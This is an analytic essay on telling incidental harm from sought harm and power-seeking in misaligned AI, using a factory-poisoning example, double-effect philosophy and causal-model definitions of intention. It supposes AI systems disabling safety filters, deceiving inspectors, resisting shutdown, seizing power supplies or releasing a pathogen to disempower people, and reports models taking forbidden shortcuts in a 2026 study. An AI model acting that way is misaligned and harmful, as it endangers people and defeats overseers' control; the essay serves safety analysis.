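# Telling catastrophic side effects from power-seeking in misaligned AI

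## The question and what depends on the answer

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is commonly and loosely called misaligned when it pursues objectives that its designers did not intend. Much of the concern about AI catastrophe is about misaligned systems that are very good at achieving their objectives. Such a system could kill a great many people because their deaths would help it, for example if they stood in its way or might have switched it off. It could also kill them as a side effect that contributes nothing to its objectives, much as building a road kills the insects in a field. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have all tried to define this difference, but they disagree about some of the cases that matter most.

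Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a factory and tells it to maximise output. Waste from the factory gets into the water of a nearby town, and residents die. This could have come about in at least three ways:

- (a) The AI does not know that the waste reaches the town.
- (b) The AI knows, and carries on, because output is all it cares about.
- (c) The AI sends the waste into the town's water on purpose, because the residents are about to get the plant closed and sick people cannot campaign.

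The town suffers the same thing each time. The versions differ in what the AI knew and in what the deaths did for it.

### Ends, means and side effects

An *end* is an outcome an agent wants for its own sake. The factory AI's end is output. A *means* is an outcome the agent causes because it helps achieve something else the agent wants. A *side effect* is an outcome the agent causes that does nothing for its goal, whether or not the agent foresaw it. So the deaths are a means in (c) and a side effect in (a) and (b). Harm is *sought* if the agent causes it as an end or a means, and *incidental* if the agent causes it as a side effect.

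An *instrumental goal* is a goal that an agent adopts as a means to another goal. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee arrives. On their account, the robot intends all of these steps, including stopping people from switching it off, although nobody gave it a wish to survive.

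"Misaligned" needs a tighter definition than the loose one above, and two influential definitions pull apart. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts behaviour as misaligned when it is unintended and the fault lies in the system's objectives. An AI that loses money on the stock market because it misjudged a share price has failed, but it was trying to do the right thing, so its behaviour is unintended without being misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company, as against one who gives a bad presentation. (He grants that he has no rigorous way of assigning a failure to objectives rather than to something else.)

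*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines an AI as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. If the AI did not know, the harm is a mistake, as when an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. The paper reads "knowingly" very broadly, to cover a bias that the system has learned as a kind of instinct, and even a system trained to sincerely believe that a harmful act is good.

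Versions (b) and (c) are misaligned on either definition. Version (a) is a mistake on Shah and colleagues' definition. On Carlsmith's, it depends on what the AI would have done had it known, which the story doesn't say. If it would have stopped, the fault was in its knowledge. If it would have carried on, its objectives were faulty all along, and its ignorance hid the fault.

### Harm and power are separate questions

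Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment, such as money, computing hardware, energy, infrastructure and social influence. An AI engages in misaligned *power-seeking* when problems with its objectives lead it to actively try to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. His examples include hacking, making backup copies of itself, lying to people about its goals, resisting retraining or shutdown, taking over factories, and directly harming or overpowering people.

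An AI would seek power in this sense mostly as a means to other goals. Carlsmith sets aside AIs that want power for its own sake, because his argument rests on *instrumental convergence*, the expectation that a capable planner with almost any faulty objective will find power useful and therefore seek it. In a rudimentary example he gives, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The training rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps because this helped them do better. Carlsmith treats convergence as an empirical claim that may have exceptions. An AI might plan cleverly towards a bad objective but never consider seizing power, perhaps because training had discouraged that line of thought. He suspects this would be hard to arrange, because the system would understand how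 power could help it and would have to keep ignoring this.

Whether an AI sought the harm it caused and whether it sought power are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible. They are easy to confuse because Carlsmith's list of power-seeking acts ends with harming people.

| | Power sought | Power not sought |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm sought** | The factory's AI poisons the residents so that they cannot close the plant: version (c). | A heat-seeking missile pursues the wrong target. |
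| **Harm incidental** | The factory's AI takes over the region's electricity supply so that nobody can cut off its machines. Patients die when the hospital loses power. | An AI in charge of an electrical grid sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, and people in town B die of cold. |

The missile and the storm-struck grid are Carlsmith's examples, but this report adds the deaths in town B. He uses both examples to illustrate misaligned behaviour in general and does not sort them this way. Versions (a) and (b) of the plant example belong with the grid, at the bottom right.

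People tend to forget the bottom-left cell. The AI there is clearly seeking power, but the deaths in the hospital don't help it gain any. If the hospital had owned a generator, the patients would have lived and the plan would have worked just as well. (An AI whose expanding industry leaves the Earth unfit for people might belong in the same cell, on a vastly larger scale.) It would be a mistake to infer that the AI wanted the patients dead because it was seeking power, or that it is safe to be around because it did not want them dead.

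### What changes with the answer

Suppose an engineer now fits a filter that catches the waste. In version (a), this solves the problem. It also solves the problem in version (b), provided that the filter doesn't hinder production, because the AI gets its output either way and has no reason to tamper with the filter. In version (c), the filter defeats the purpose of the plan, so the AI has a reason to disable it or find another poison. If the engineer blocks that too, the AI still has a reason to try again.

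Whether the AI sought the harm matters in practice mainly because an agent that needs the harm will work around attempts to prevent it, while one that doesn't will accept a harmless alternative that barely interferes with its goal. If the filter slows production by a tenth, the AI in (b) also has a reason to bypass it, and perhaps to deceive the inspector who comes to check. It would then have started to seek power because preventing the deaths slows production, even though it still has no use for the deaths themselves.

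An alternative could also remove the AI's reason to poison the residents in (c), but it would have to be a licence that they could not revoke rather than a cleaner process. Whether anyone should grant such an AI that licence is a separate question. In general, an alternative to incidental harm has to achieve the original goal without the harm, while an alternative to harm used as a means has to provide whatever the harm was meant to achieve.

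In a later essay on when an AI would "go rogue", Carlsmith develops this idea into a general comparison between the AI's best option that involves seizing power and its best option that does not. The AI's choice depends on how much it wants the power, how averse it is to what it would have to do to get it, how averse it is to trying and failing, and how content it is with the peaceful option. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking the payment system, with even odds of getting away with it and a life on the run if she does. Whether she tries depends a good deal on how much she likes her job. So a good enough alternative can remove the motive to seize power even where power would be useful. The reasons against seizing power weigh less for an AI that could take over easily and by many routes, because it barely has to consider failure and can probably find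 a route that its scruples do not cover. A slight advantage in having the power may then be enough to motivate a takeover.

Some experimental evidence suggests that present-day systems behave differently depending on whether they have an alternative. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on office-like computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. One shortcut was to cover a budget shortfall with another team's credits without the finance department's approval. When the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the approved procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 if the experimenters had blocked that procedure. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. In a separate comparison, where the rules permitted the shortcut, the models took it 7.6 percentage points less often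 when it no longer helped with the task.

The shortcuts in these tasks were means to an end, so the result bears on the second kind of alternative, which supplies what a forbidden act would have delivered. It provides little evidence about incidental harm, and the stakes were low. Two of the ten models took about two thirds of all the shortcuts. In most runs with the approved procedure blocked, the models took no shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning coherently against its users.

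Whether the AI sought *power* matters for a different practical reason, which is that a power-seeking AI would be working against the people who want to contain it, possibly with more skill than they have. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but isn't trying to spread or to avoid the clean-up. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to being adversarial, since they have been optimised to replicate, but they too lack the relevant kind of intelligence.

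He concludes from this that an AI that does not seek power can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and will not fight to keep that power when people step in. He therefore finds it much harder to see how people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity as a whole. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

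The adversary here doesn't have to want to hurt anybody. The AI that took over the electricity supply had no interest in the hospital, but it will still resist anyone who tries to reconnect the patients. The missile was built to hit something, but the army will meet no resistance if it scraps the rest of the batch.

The absence of power-seeking is less reassuring the more power a system started with. Carlsmith's argument looks strong for the AI in charge of one factory, but weaker for a system that people have already put in charge of a country's power stations, or in any case where the harm happens too fast to correct. Uuk and colleagues also describe a passive form of losing control, which can happen without any AI resisting anyone. Under competitive pressure, people delegate more and more decisions to AI until nobody can follow the decisions well enough to oversee them. Their own assessment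 leaves this form out and covers only AI that seeks power, for which they still find the evidence thin. After rating 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025, they judge loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase they say describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

The choice of dividing line starts to matter for safety work in version (b) of the plant example. Shah and colleagues sort risks by the precautions they call for. They argue that where there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can cut the risk drastically, so they leave AI mistakes out of their plan. They class a system that knowingly does harm as an adversary, and one of their precautions is to treat it as a company would treat an employee it cannot trust. That puts the AI in (b) in the same category as the one in (c). Carlsmith's division groups it with the storm-struck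 grid, as misaligned and harmful but far less dangerous than a system that seeks power. Both classifications capture something true about the AI in (b). It will not resist a free filter, but telling it about the deaths will not change what it does either, whereas in (a) telling the AI might be enough to fix the problem.

The proposed tests for sought harm disagree about the same case. The *dependence test*, which philosophers usually discuss using examples of wartime bombers, checks whether the AI's reason for its choice would weaken or vanish if it could get what the harm contributes to its goal in some other way. Only (c) meets this test. The *foresight test* checks whether the AI knew, or should have known, that the harm would follow, so it also includes (b) and possibly (a). This test is appealing because, as *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021)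 argues, a narrow idea of intent can pass off unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. The *indifference test* checks whether the harm had any weight of its own in the AI's goal, for or against. It gives the same answer for (b) and (c), since even the AI in (c) would have been just as content if the residents had moved away.

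## The view that harm is sought when the plan needs it

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) contains an early version of the dependence test. Bentham separates consequences that a person intends *directly* from those he intends only *obliquely*. A person directly intends a consequence if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that moved him to act. He obliquely intends it if he saw that it was likely but the prospect was not one of those causes. Direct intention is *ultimate* if the prospect would have been enough to move him by itself, and *mediate* if it moved him only because the consequence seemed to lead to something else.

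Bentham illustrates this with the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought he might hit the king, the killing was unintentional. If he was aiming at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, he intended the death obliquely. If he killed the king to rob the body, he intended the death directly but mediately, and if he did it out of hatred, he intended it ultimately. Versions (a), (b) and (c) of the plant example match the first three cases. None matches the fourth, because the factory's AI hates nobody. Bentham still counted oblique intention as a kind of intention, and Henry Sidgwick and parts of the criminal law likewise treat foreseen harm as intended.

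The word "prospect" is important. Suppose that in version (b) the residents become too ill to keep campaigning against the plant. Their illness has helped the AI, but it is still a side effect because the AI did not act in the expectation of that help. An investigator who looked only at who had gained would misclassify the case.

### Two bombers

Philosophers usually test the idea with two wartime pilots. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces the version in Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. After much worry, he has decided that the damage to the enemy's war effort outweighs this harm. Both pilots know that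 children will die, and both raids weaken the enemy equally.

The pair became famous because of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). One can reject the doctrine and still think that the pilots intend different things. Bratman says he is mainly interested in the psychology rather than the moral principle.

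Di Nucci points out in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that the story leaves open what the two pilots believe about causes. If they believe the same things, Terror Bomber presumably knew that bombing the munitions plant would work too, and it is odd that he targeted the children. Perhaps that choice is what makes him seem worse. Similarly, before inferring an AI's motive from the option it took, one should find out which other options it thought it had.

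Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who doubted that the difference between the pilots has any moral weight, tried to express it by asking whether each pilot would have been less likely to go if he had believed that no civilians would die. It is surprisingly hard to get different answers. If each pilot changes only that belief, Terror Bomber still believes that his raid will break the enemy's morale, so both fly. If each also changes everything he would infer from it, both stay at home. Terror Bomber concludes that morale will hold, and Strategic Bomber, who thinks that the munitions plant can't blow up without killing people nearby, concludes that his bombs would miss.

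Bennett's solution was to let each pilot revise his beliefs about the effects of the deaths but not about their causes. Terror Bomber then calls off the raid and Strategic Bomber goes ahead. This is the dependence test in ordinary words, and causal models express the same restriction mathematically.

### Signs of an intended outcome

Asking an agent a hypothetical question only helps if one can trust the answer. Bratman's theory is useful because it also describes how an intention affects an agent's other reasoning and its conduct. He thinks of intentions as parts of plans. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of one of his later books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists some of the demands he thinks plans make on a rational agent. The agent has to fill in a sketchy plan with workable smaller ones, avoid holding plans that it could not carry out together, and stick to its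 plan unless it has a special reason to drop it. An intended outcome should therefore leave three marks on the agent's reasoning and conduct.

One sign that an agent seeks an outcome is that it reasons about how to bring it about. Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full and which bombs will kill the people inside. Strategic Bomber may think about the children just as much, and in Bratman's description he has lost sleep over them, but he never has to work out how to make sure they die. Similarly, the AI in the plant example might have many reasons to model in detail how toxic its waste is, but if it works out which dose will keep the residents in bed until the hearing, it is trying to make them ill.

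Another sign that an agent seeks an outcome is that it *rejects plans that conflict with the outcome*. Suppose both pilots could also order a troop movement that would help the war effort but would frighten the enemy into evacuating the school. Strategic Bomber can order it and still bomb the munitions plant, but Terror Bomber can't order it without undermining his own plan, which needs the children to be in the school. In the plant example, a filter that doesn't reduce output would conflict with the harm in the same way, and only the AI in version (c) has a reason to reject it.

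The remaining mark is that the agent *adjusts its conduct to secure the outcome*. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber changes his target, but Strategic Bomber does not. Bennett imagined a victim staggering to his feet in the rubble. Terror Bomber has a reason to drop another bomb on him, while Strategic Bomber may be glad he survived. Bennett did not think this made a moral difference. The doctrine of double effect is supposed to apply even when the deaths are certain, and in that case the bomber has nothing to adjust to.

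That may be a good argument against the doctrine, but it doesn't help someone trying to stop an AI. Outside philosophers' examples, the deaths are not certain, and whether the AI will try again after a failed attempt is a large part of what that person wants to know.

Bennett also noticed that persistence is limited as evidence of intent. A tactical bomber may overcome political opposition, fix his bomb sights and dodge the enemy's air defences, all while skilfully pursuing a course that includes the victim's death. He stops only where the route to the death diverges from the route to his goal. So if the AI in version (b) fights off an inspector who wants to stop the production line, that doesn't show that it wants anyone poisoned. To find out, one has to look at what it does when it could keep the line running without the poison.

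Duff gives a simpler test in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*: an agent intends an outcome if its action would have been at least a partial failure without that outcome. In Duff's example, a man named Barrett set off a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape, and the explosion killed twelve people living nearby. The hole in the wall would have been just as big if nobody had died, so Barrett did not intend the deaths. (Duff thinks Barrett was still guilty of murder if he was sure that people would die, but because of what he foresaw, not what he intended.) Likewise, a man who flees London on the first available plane, knowing that it is going to Manchester, does not intend to go to Manchester, because he would still have escaped if the plane had landed at Luton.

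People can easily misapply this check by mistaking evidence of a failure for the failure itself. Strategic Bomber will be dismayed to hear that nobody at the school was hurt, because it probably means that he missed. The AI in version (b) might similarly investigate an unusually quiet week at the town's clinic, in case the production line has stopped. Neither reaction shows that the agent wanted the harm. The check is whether the agent would still be dissatisfied after learning that it had achieved its goal without the harm.

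### Using people and clearing them out of the way

Terror Bomber and the AI in version (c) both harm people because it serves their plans, but the victims play different parts in these plans. Warren Quinn called agency *opportunistic* when the agent benefits from having the victims there to use, and *eliminative* when the agent removes the victims because they are an obstacle.

Terror Bomber is opportunistic, since he needs a population to terrorise. The AI in version (c) is eliminative, since it would have been better off if the residents had never lived there.

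Both cases meet the dependence test, but they lead to different predictions. If everyone leaves the town, the factory's AI no longer has a reason to poison them, whereas Terror Bomber has to follow them or find another target. Much of the worry about AI takeover concerns eliminative harm, since the systems would be killing people who might switch them off. But an AI that killed a few people to frighten the rest into obedience would be using its victims, as Terror Bomber does.

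Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that such choices are wrong partly because the agent presumes that the victim is available for its purposes. This describes Terror Bomber very well, but it fits the AI in version (c) less well, since that AI has no use for the residents.

### Does the terror bomber need anyone dead?

Bennett argued against the assumption made so far, that Terror Bomber needs the civilians to die. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) explain in *Quinn on Double Effect* that, on Bennett's argument, Terror Bomber only needs the civilians to be "as good as dead", and to seem dead, until the war is over. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, adds a case that needs no miracle. If the civilians hid in deep shelters until after the surrender,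 and their government believed them dead, Terror Bomber would still get everything he wanted.

The argument relies on what McMahan calls the narrow conception of an intended means, on which an agent may intend only what it believes is strictly necessary for its end. The *belief* that the civilians are dead breaks the enemy's morale. So the pilot intends to produce that belief, and whatever has to happen to the civilians' bodies to produce it, but he doesn't intend that they die. The signs of intention from the last section seem to support this conclusion. He wouldn't consider the raid a failure if everyone had secretly survived, and he has no reason to bomb a survivor whom nobody else will ever see.

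Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the death is so close to what the pilot intends that it seems absurd to say the pilot didn't intend it. Fischer and colleagues quote an example from Philippa Foot. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising, and the people trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they meant only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. But she admitted that it would be hard to say how close a harm must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too.

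If the narrow conception is right, the problem affects far more than a few strange examples. McMahan observes that a plan very rarely requires, in the strictest sense, that someone be dead, so very few killings would count as intended. The problem arises even in version (c) of the plant example, where the AI needs the residents to be too ill to campaign. Strictly speaking, their sickness is the means, and any deaths that follow from it are a side effect.

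### Replies to the problem

Foot considered the obvious reply, which is to treat anything very close to what the agent literally aims at as part of the aim. McMahan raises a difficulty for this reply. Suppose that someone attacks you and your only defence is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. You plausibly intend only to stop the attacker, although you know that the flames will kill him. But his death is about as close to his being stopped as the civilians' deaths are to their seeming dead. So if closeness means that the pilot intends to kill the civilians, it seems to mean that you intend to kill the attacker.

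Our intuitions about closeness are a poor guide to what an agent was trying to achieve, because they may depend on whether we disapprove of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe suggesting that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it.

Even if killing the civilians and making them seem dead are the same event under two descriptions, one can, as McMahan says, intend an event under one description and not under another. A pilot who bombs a crowd without knowing that his cousins are in it intends to bomb the crowd but doesn't intend to bomb his cousins.

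A better reply is that the pilot makes the civilians seem dead by killing them, so their deaths are a means to a means. McMahan again objects that this would also make the attacker's death a means of stopping him. But the two cases look different. The bombed civilians seem dead because they *are* dead, and the pilot, who has arranged no hoax, relies on this. The attacker stops because he is on fire, and he would have stopped even if a hospital had saved him later.

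This reply arguably shows that the pilot intends to put the civilians' bodies out of action, but not that the pilot intends this to be permanent. The pilot gains nothing from the civilians' staying dead once the enemy has surrendered, so Bennett concluded that the pilot intends only that they be out of action for a while and merely expects it to last forever. Gilbert Harman suggested that an agent who has never thought of separating the temporary state from the permanent one can't be said to intend one without the other. This works for an unreflective pilot, but not for a pilot who has learned the distinction from Bennett, or perhaps for an AI that plans in fine detail.

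Duff tries to say when two outcomes are really one. He first proposes that an agent who intends one outcome also intends whatever it logically entails. If you intend to hide a corpse, you also intend to prevent its burial, because if somebody buries it you have failed to hide it. But Duff finds it clearer that a person who intends to behead someone intends their death than that beheading *logically* entails death. So he suggests a looser criterion, that one outcome could not possibly occur without the other. It is not enough that the other is certain to follow in the ordinary course of events. He says he is unsure about this criterion.

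The looser criterion works for the case of the cavers, because blowing a person into small pieces always kills them. It doesn't work for Bennett's pilot, because people can seem dead while still alive, as McMahan's civilians do in their shelters.

Duff also concedes that the answer sometimes depends on what the law ought to forbid. A man named Steane made radio broadcasts for Germany during the Second World War after threats to his family. He intended to assist the enemy if "assisting" means doing what the enemy asks in support of its war effort, but not if it means making the enemy more likely to win. A court can choose between these meanings by deciding what it wants to punish, but someone who needs to predict what an AI will do next can't settle the matter that way.

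Quinn hoped to avoid the question of closeness. On his account, it is enough that the agent deliberately involves people in something to further its purpose and that they come to harm as a result, even if the agent doesn't intend the harm. Terror Bomber intends his bombs to hit the civilians, so he meets this condition whether or not he needs them dead.

This criterion also fits many harmless people. Fischer and colleagues imagine that Jack lies to Sam to get him out of the library, so that he can ask Mary for a date in private. On his way to the coffeehouse, Sam dies in a collision with a drunk driver. Jack deliberately involved Sam in his plans, and Sam was harmed as a result, but Jack is hardly comparable to a terror bomber. In a similar example from McMahan, you ask your rich uncle to go out in the rain and roll up your car windows, and lightning kills him.

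Quinn limits his principle to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the intention behind them. This resolves the uncle case but not Sam's, because Sam had a right not to be deceived. The limit also has a drawback: if you had sent your uncle out *hoping* that the lightning would strike him, you still would not have violated any right of his by asking about the windows, so Quinn's principle does not count what you did as specially wrong.

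McMahan therefore includes the agent's beliefs in the definition. An agent does the suspect kind of harm if it intends some effect on a person and believes that this effect is either harmful itself or enough, in the circumstances, to cause serious harm or make it highly probable. The terror bomber and the flame-thrower user both meet this condition, but McMahan thinks the attacker's guilt excuses the flame-thrower user. The nephew who was only worried about his car does not meet it, because a one-in-a-million risk does not make serious harm highly probable.

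This reply sorts the cases best, but only by giving up the claim that the terror bomber needs anyone to die. It implies only that he needs something he knows will kill them. Like the foresight test, it depends on what the agent expected, but only for people whom the agent's plan deliberately affects. It therefore covers the deaths in version (c) of the plant example, provided that the AI expected the poison to kill, but not those in version (b), where the AI had no plans for the residents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that no clear resolution of the problem has emerged, which seems right if a resolution has to show that the deaths themselves were intended.

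### An AI that needs people disempowered

Suppose an AI wants to stop anyone from interfering with it, so it releases a pathogen that it expects to incapacitate almost everyone and kill most of them. Like the person with the flame-thrower, it needs to stop people and knows that what stops them will kill them. The deaths are a side effect on the narrow conception, but on McMahan's definition the AI has done the suspect kind of harm.

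Even on the narrow conception, the AI sought harm. It set out to make people helpless so that it could gain power, and making people helpless is a terrible thing to do to them even if they all live. The only dispute is whether it also sought their deaths.

This dispute matters less than it seems to for predicting what the AI will do. We can describe what the AI needs as narrowly as possible and ask what it would do to protect that, without deciding whether it "really" intended the deaths. Suppose doctors find a drug that keeps patients alive but bedridden. The AI has no reason to interfere, but if the drug gets people back to work, the AI has a reason to destroy it. Likewise, it will hunt down only the survivors who can still act against it.

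One part of Bennett's argument is weaker here than it was for the pilot, because the pilot's war ends and it wouldn't matter to him if the civilians recovered afterwards. An AI that wants to keep control permanently needs people to stay incapacitated. That is much closer to needing them dead, though not the same, since the AI might keep them sedated or locked up.

In some cases the gap closes completely. Patients may recover, and prisoners may escape or find allies. If the AI chose to kill people because the dead can't come back and fight, then their deaths were a means to its security, even on the narrow conception. But if it chose a lethal pathogen only because that was quicker to make than a disabling one, and it expected disabled people to stay disabled, then the deaths added nothing to its security.

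These two AIs would kill the same people in the same way. Their preferences would differ if a pathogen that disabled people without killing them became just as quick to make. The AI that was only in a hurry would have no reason to prefer the lethal pathogen, while the AI that feared a comeback would keep using it until it was convinced that the survivors could never threaten it.

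## The dependence test in causal models

In a mathematical model of cause and effect, one can set a single event to a chosen value, leave its causes alone and work out what follows. This operation imposes the restriction Bennett put on his pilots. Ward and colleagues use it to turn the dependence test into a definition one can calculate with.

### Decisions, events and utilities

A causal influence model represents a choice with a diagram and equations. The diagram has a *decision node* for what the agent chooses, *chance nodes* for events in the world, and *utility nodes* for how well things go by the agent's own standards. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow into the decision node means that the agent observes something before it chooses.

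The equations calculate each event's value from the nodes that point to it and a random factor outside the diagram. The decision has no equation until the agent adopts a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Ward and colleagues call one complete assignment of the random factors a *setting*. Together, a policy and a setting determine the value of everything else in the model.

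People first used diagrams of this kind to help them make decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used them to predict what a machine-learning system will try to influence. In version (b) of the plant example, two paths lead from the decision. One goes through output to the AI's utility, and the other goes through the waste in the river to the residents' illness and ends there. In version (c), the second path continues from the illness to the campaign, then to whether the plant stays open, and then to output and utility.

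An *intervention* replaces one of the equations with a value we choose from outside the model. If we intervene to make the residents healthy, the river stays dirty, because we have cut the arrow from the waste to the illness. The intervention can change only the illness and its effects. For the same reason, if we intervene to make the children survive, Strategic Bomber no longer has to conclude that his bombs missed.

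A model can represent the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues use the agent's beliefs for their main definition of intention, but they also give a behavioural version, which infers intentions from how a system adapts. They illustrate the role of beliefs with an old philosophical example. A man on his way to kill his uncle gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man's model has separate nodes for the pedestrian and the uncle, so he kills his uncle without intending to. Similarly, the AI in version (a) has no arrow in its model from the waste to the town, so it cannot intend the illness.

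### Building up the definition

Ward and colleagues start from a simple version of the definition. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action guaranteed the same outcome. Someone who waters her plants intends them to grow, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

Their main example of a side effect is Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys his neighbour Alice's car in the process. Suppose that the insurance pays 10, the fire costs Bob 2, and he doesn't care whether the car is destroyed. Burning the garage is worth 8 to him, and leaving it alone 0. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he would no longer have a reason to burn it. He therefore intends to collect the money. If the car were certain to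 be destroyed without a fire, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, and he would have as much reason to burn it as before. He therefore does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

An agent may also try to influence something without intending the outcome that results. Ward and colleagues use an example from Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), in which a robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The patient dies. Suppose that survival is worth 100 to the robot, operating subtracts 1, and the chance of success is one in ten. Operating is then worth 9 on average. Withholding surgery is worth 0, and guaranteeing that it ended in death would not raise that value, because the robot was trying to avoid death. The robot therefore intends the patient's survival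 when the surgery works, but does not intend the patient's death when it fails.

This simple version goes wrong when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5, so donating is worth a net 7. If she could have any one of the benefits for free, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate. Testing the benefits one at a time therefore suggests that she intends none of them.

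The second version of the definition counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a group of outcomes that together pass the test, and no smaller group within it passes. If Alice could have any two of the benefits for free, keeping her money would be worth 8, which is more than 7. Each benefit belongs to a pair like this, so she intends each of them. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, but she doesn't intend that, because any group that passes with the newsletter in it also passes without it.

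Ward and colleagues present this as a solution for reasons that are each too weak to move the agent alone. More precisely, the simple test fails when the agent would still act on the remaining reasons. If donating cost Alice 9, each reason would still be too weak alone, but the test would work, because her net gain from donating would be only 3 and getting a single benefit for free would be enough to stop her.

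The same thing can happen with harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants two people, Rufus and Sibella, dead and values each death at 50. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the simple test implies that he intended to kill neither of them. An AI that poisons a town for two reasons it considers good should not be judged more leniently than an AI that has only one.

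The last refinement excludes outcomes that the agent wanted but got by luck. Suppose a spy signals to enemy submarines to send them into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends them to go east when the minefield is in the east and west when it is in the west. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and happens to enter the minefield. The spy wanted this but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. Ward and colleagues therefore tie intention to particular settings, and guarantee the outcome only in those where the agent's choice was meant to produce it.

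### The inequality

The full definition compares the policy the agent followed, π, with an alternative that it could have followed, π′. Writing EU for the agent's expected utility, which is the average of its utility over all settings, weighted by their probability, the central condition is:

> EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W as π would have made it)

The left-hand side is what the agent expects from its actual policy, π. Y is a set of events in the model, and W lists the settings in which we hold each event fixed, which can differ between events. On the right-hand side, the agent follows the alternative policy, π′, but in the settings in W each event in Y takes the value it would take under π. Outside W, the events in Y take their values under π′. If the inequality holds, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer π to π′ once the events in Y are fixed in this way.

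An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a particular setting if three things are true:

- The outcome belongs to some set Y, and the setting belongs to the part of W that goes with that outcome.
- The inequality holds for at least one of the alternative policies under consideration.
- Y and W are minimal, which means that the inequality would fail if we dropped any of the events or any of the settings.

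Without the minimality condition, any side effect could count as intended if it were grouped with something the agent wanted. If Bob could have both the insurance money and the wrecked car without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so the pair satisfies the inequality. But the money satisfies it alone, so the pair is not minimal and the car is excluded.

The condition can also remove too much. Suppose that the night has an 85% chance of being dry and is otherwise wet, that Bob doesn't know which it will be, and that the insurer pays in full either way. A guaranteed payment on dry nights alone is worth 8.5 on average, which already beats the 8 he gets from the fire. The wet nights are then superfluous, so no minimal set includes them. Read literally, the definition implies that Bob intends to collect the money if it is dry but not if it rains, which is silly, and this happens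 only because the fire costs him something. The flaw is in the details of the definition rather than the idea behind it, but it would matter to anyone who ran the definition as a program and trusted the output.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in its own model. Roughly, the outcome would not have happened without the decision. So an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes is inevitable. If the AI in version (c) believed that the residents would soon fall ill from some other cause whatever it did, it could not intend their illness, even if it welcomed it.

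### What the diagram shows without numbers

The arrows alone can show that some outcomes were not intended. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path of arrows from the decision to a utility node. This means the agent must be able to influence the outcome, and the outcome must affect what the agent cares about. Alice's car does not meet the second condition, because no path leads from the car to Bob's utility. The residents' illness does not meet it in version (b), but does in version (c).

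A missing path rules out intention, but finding a path is only a reason to check the numbers. For any diagram with such a path, there are some equations under which the agent intends the outcome, but the equations in the case at hand may be different. Even a harm that benefits the agent only slightly lies on such a path.

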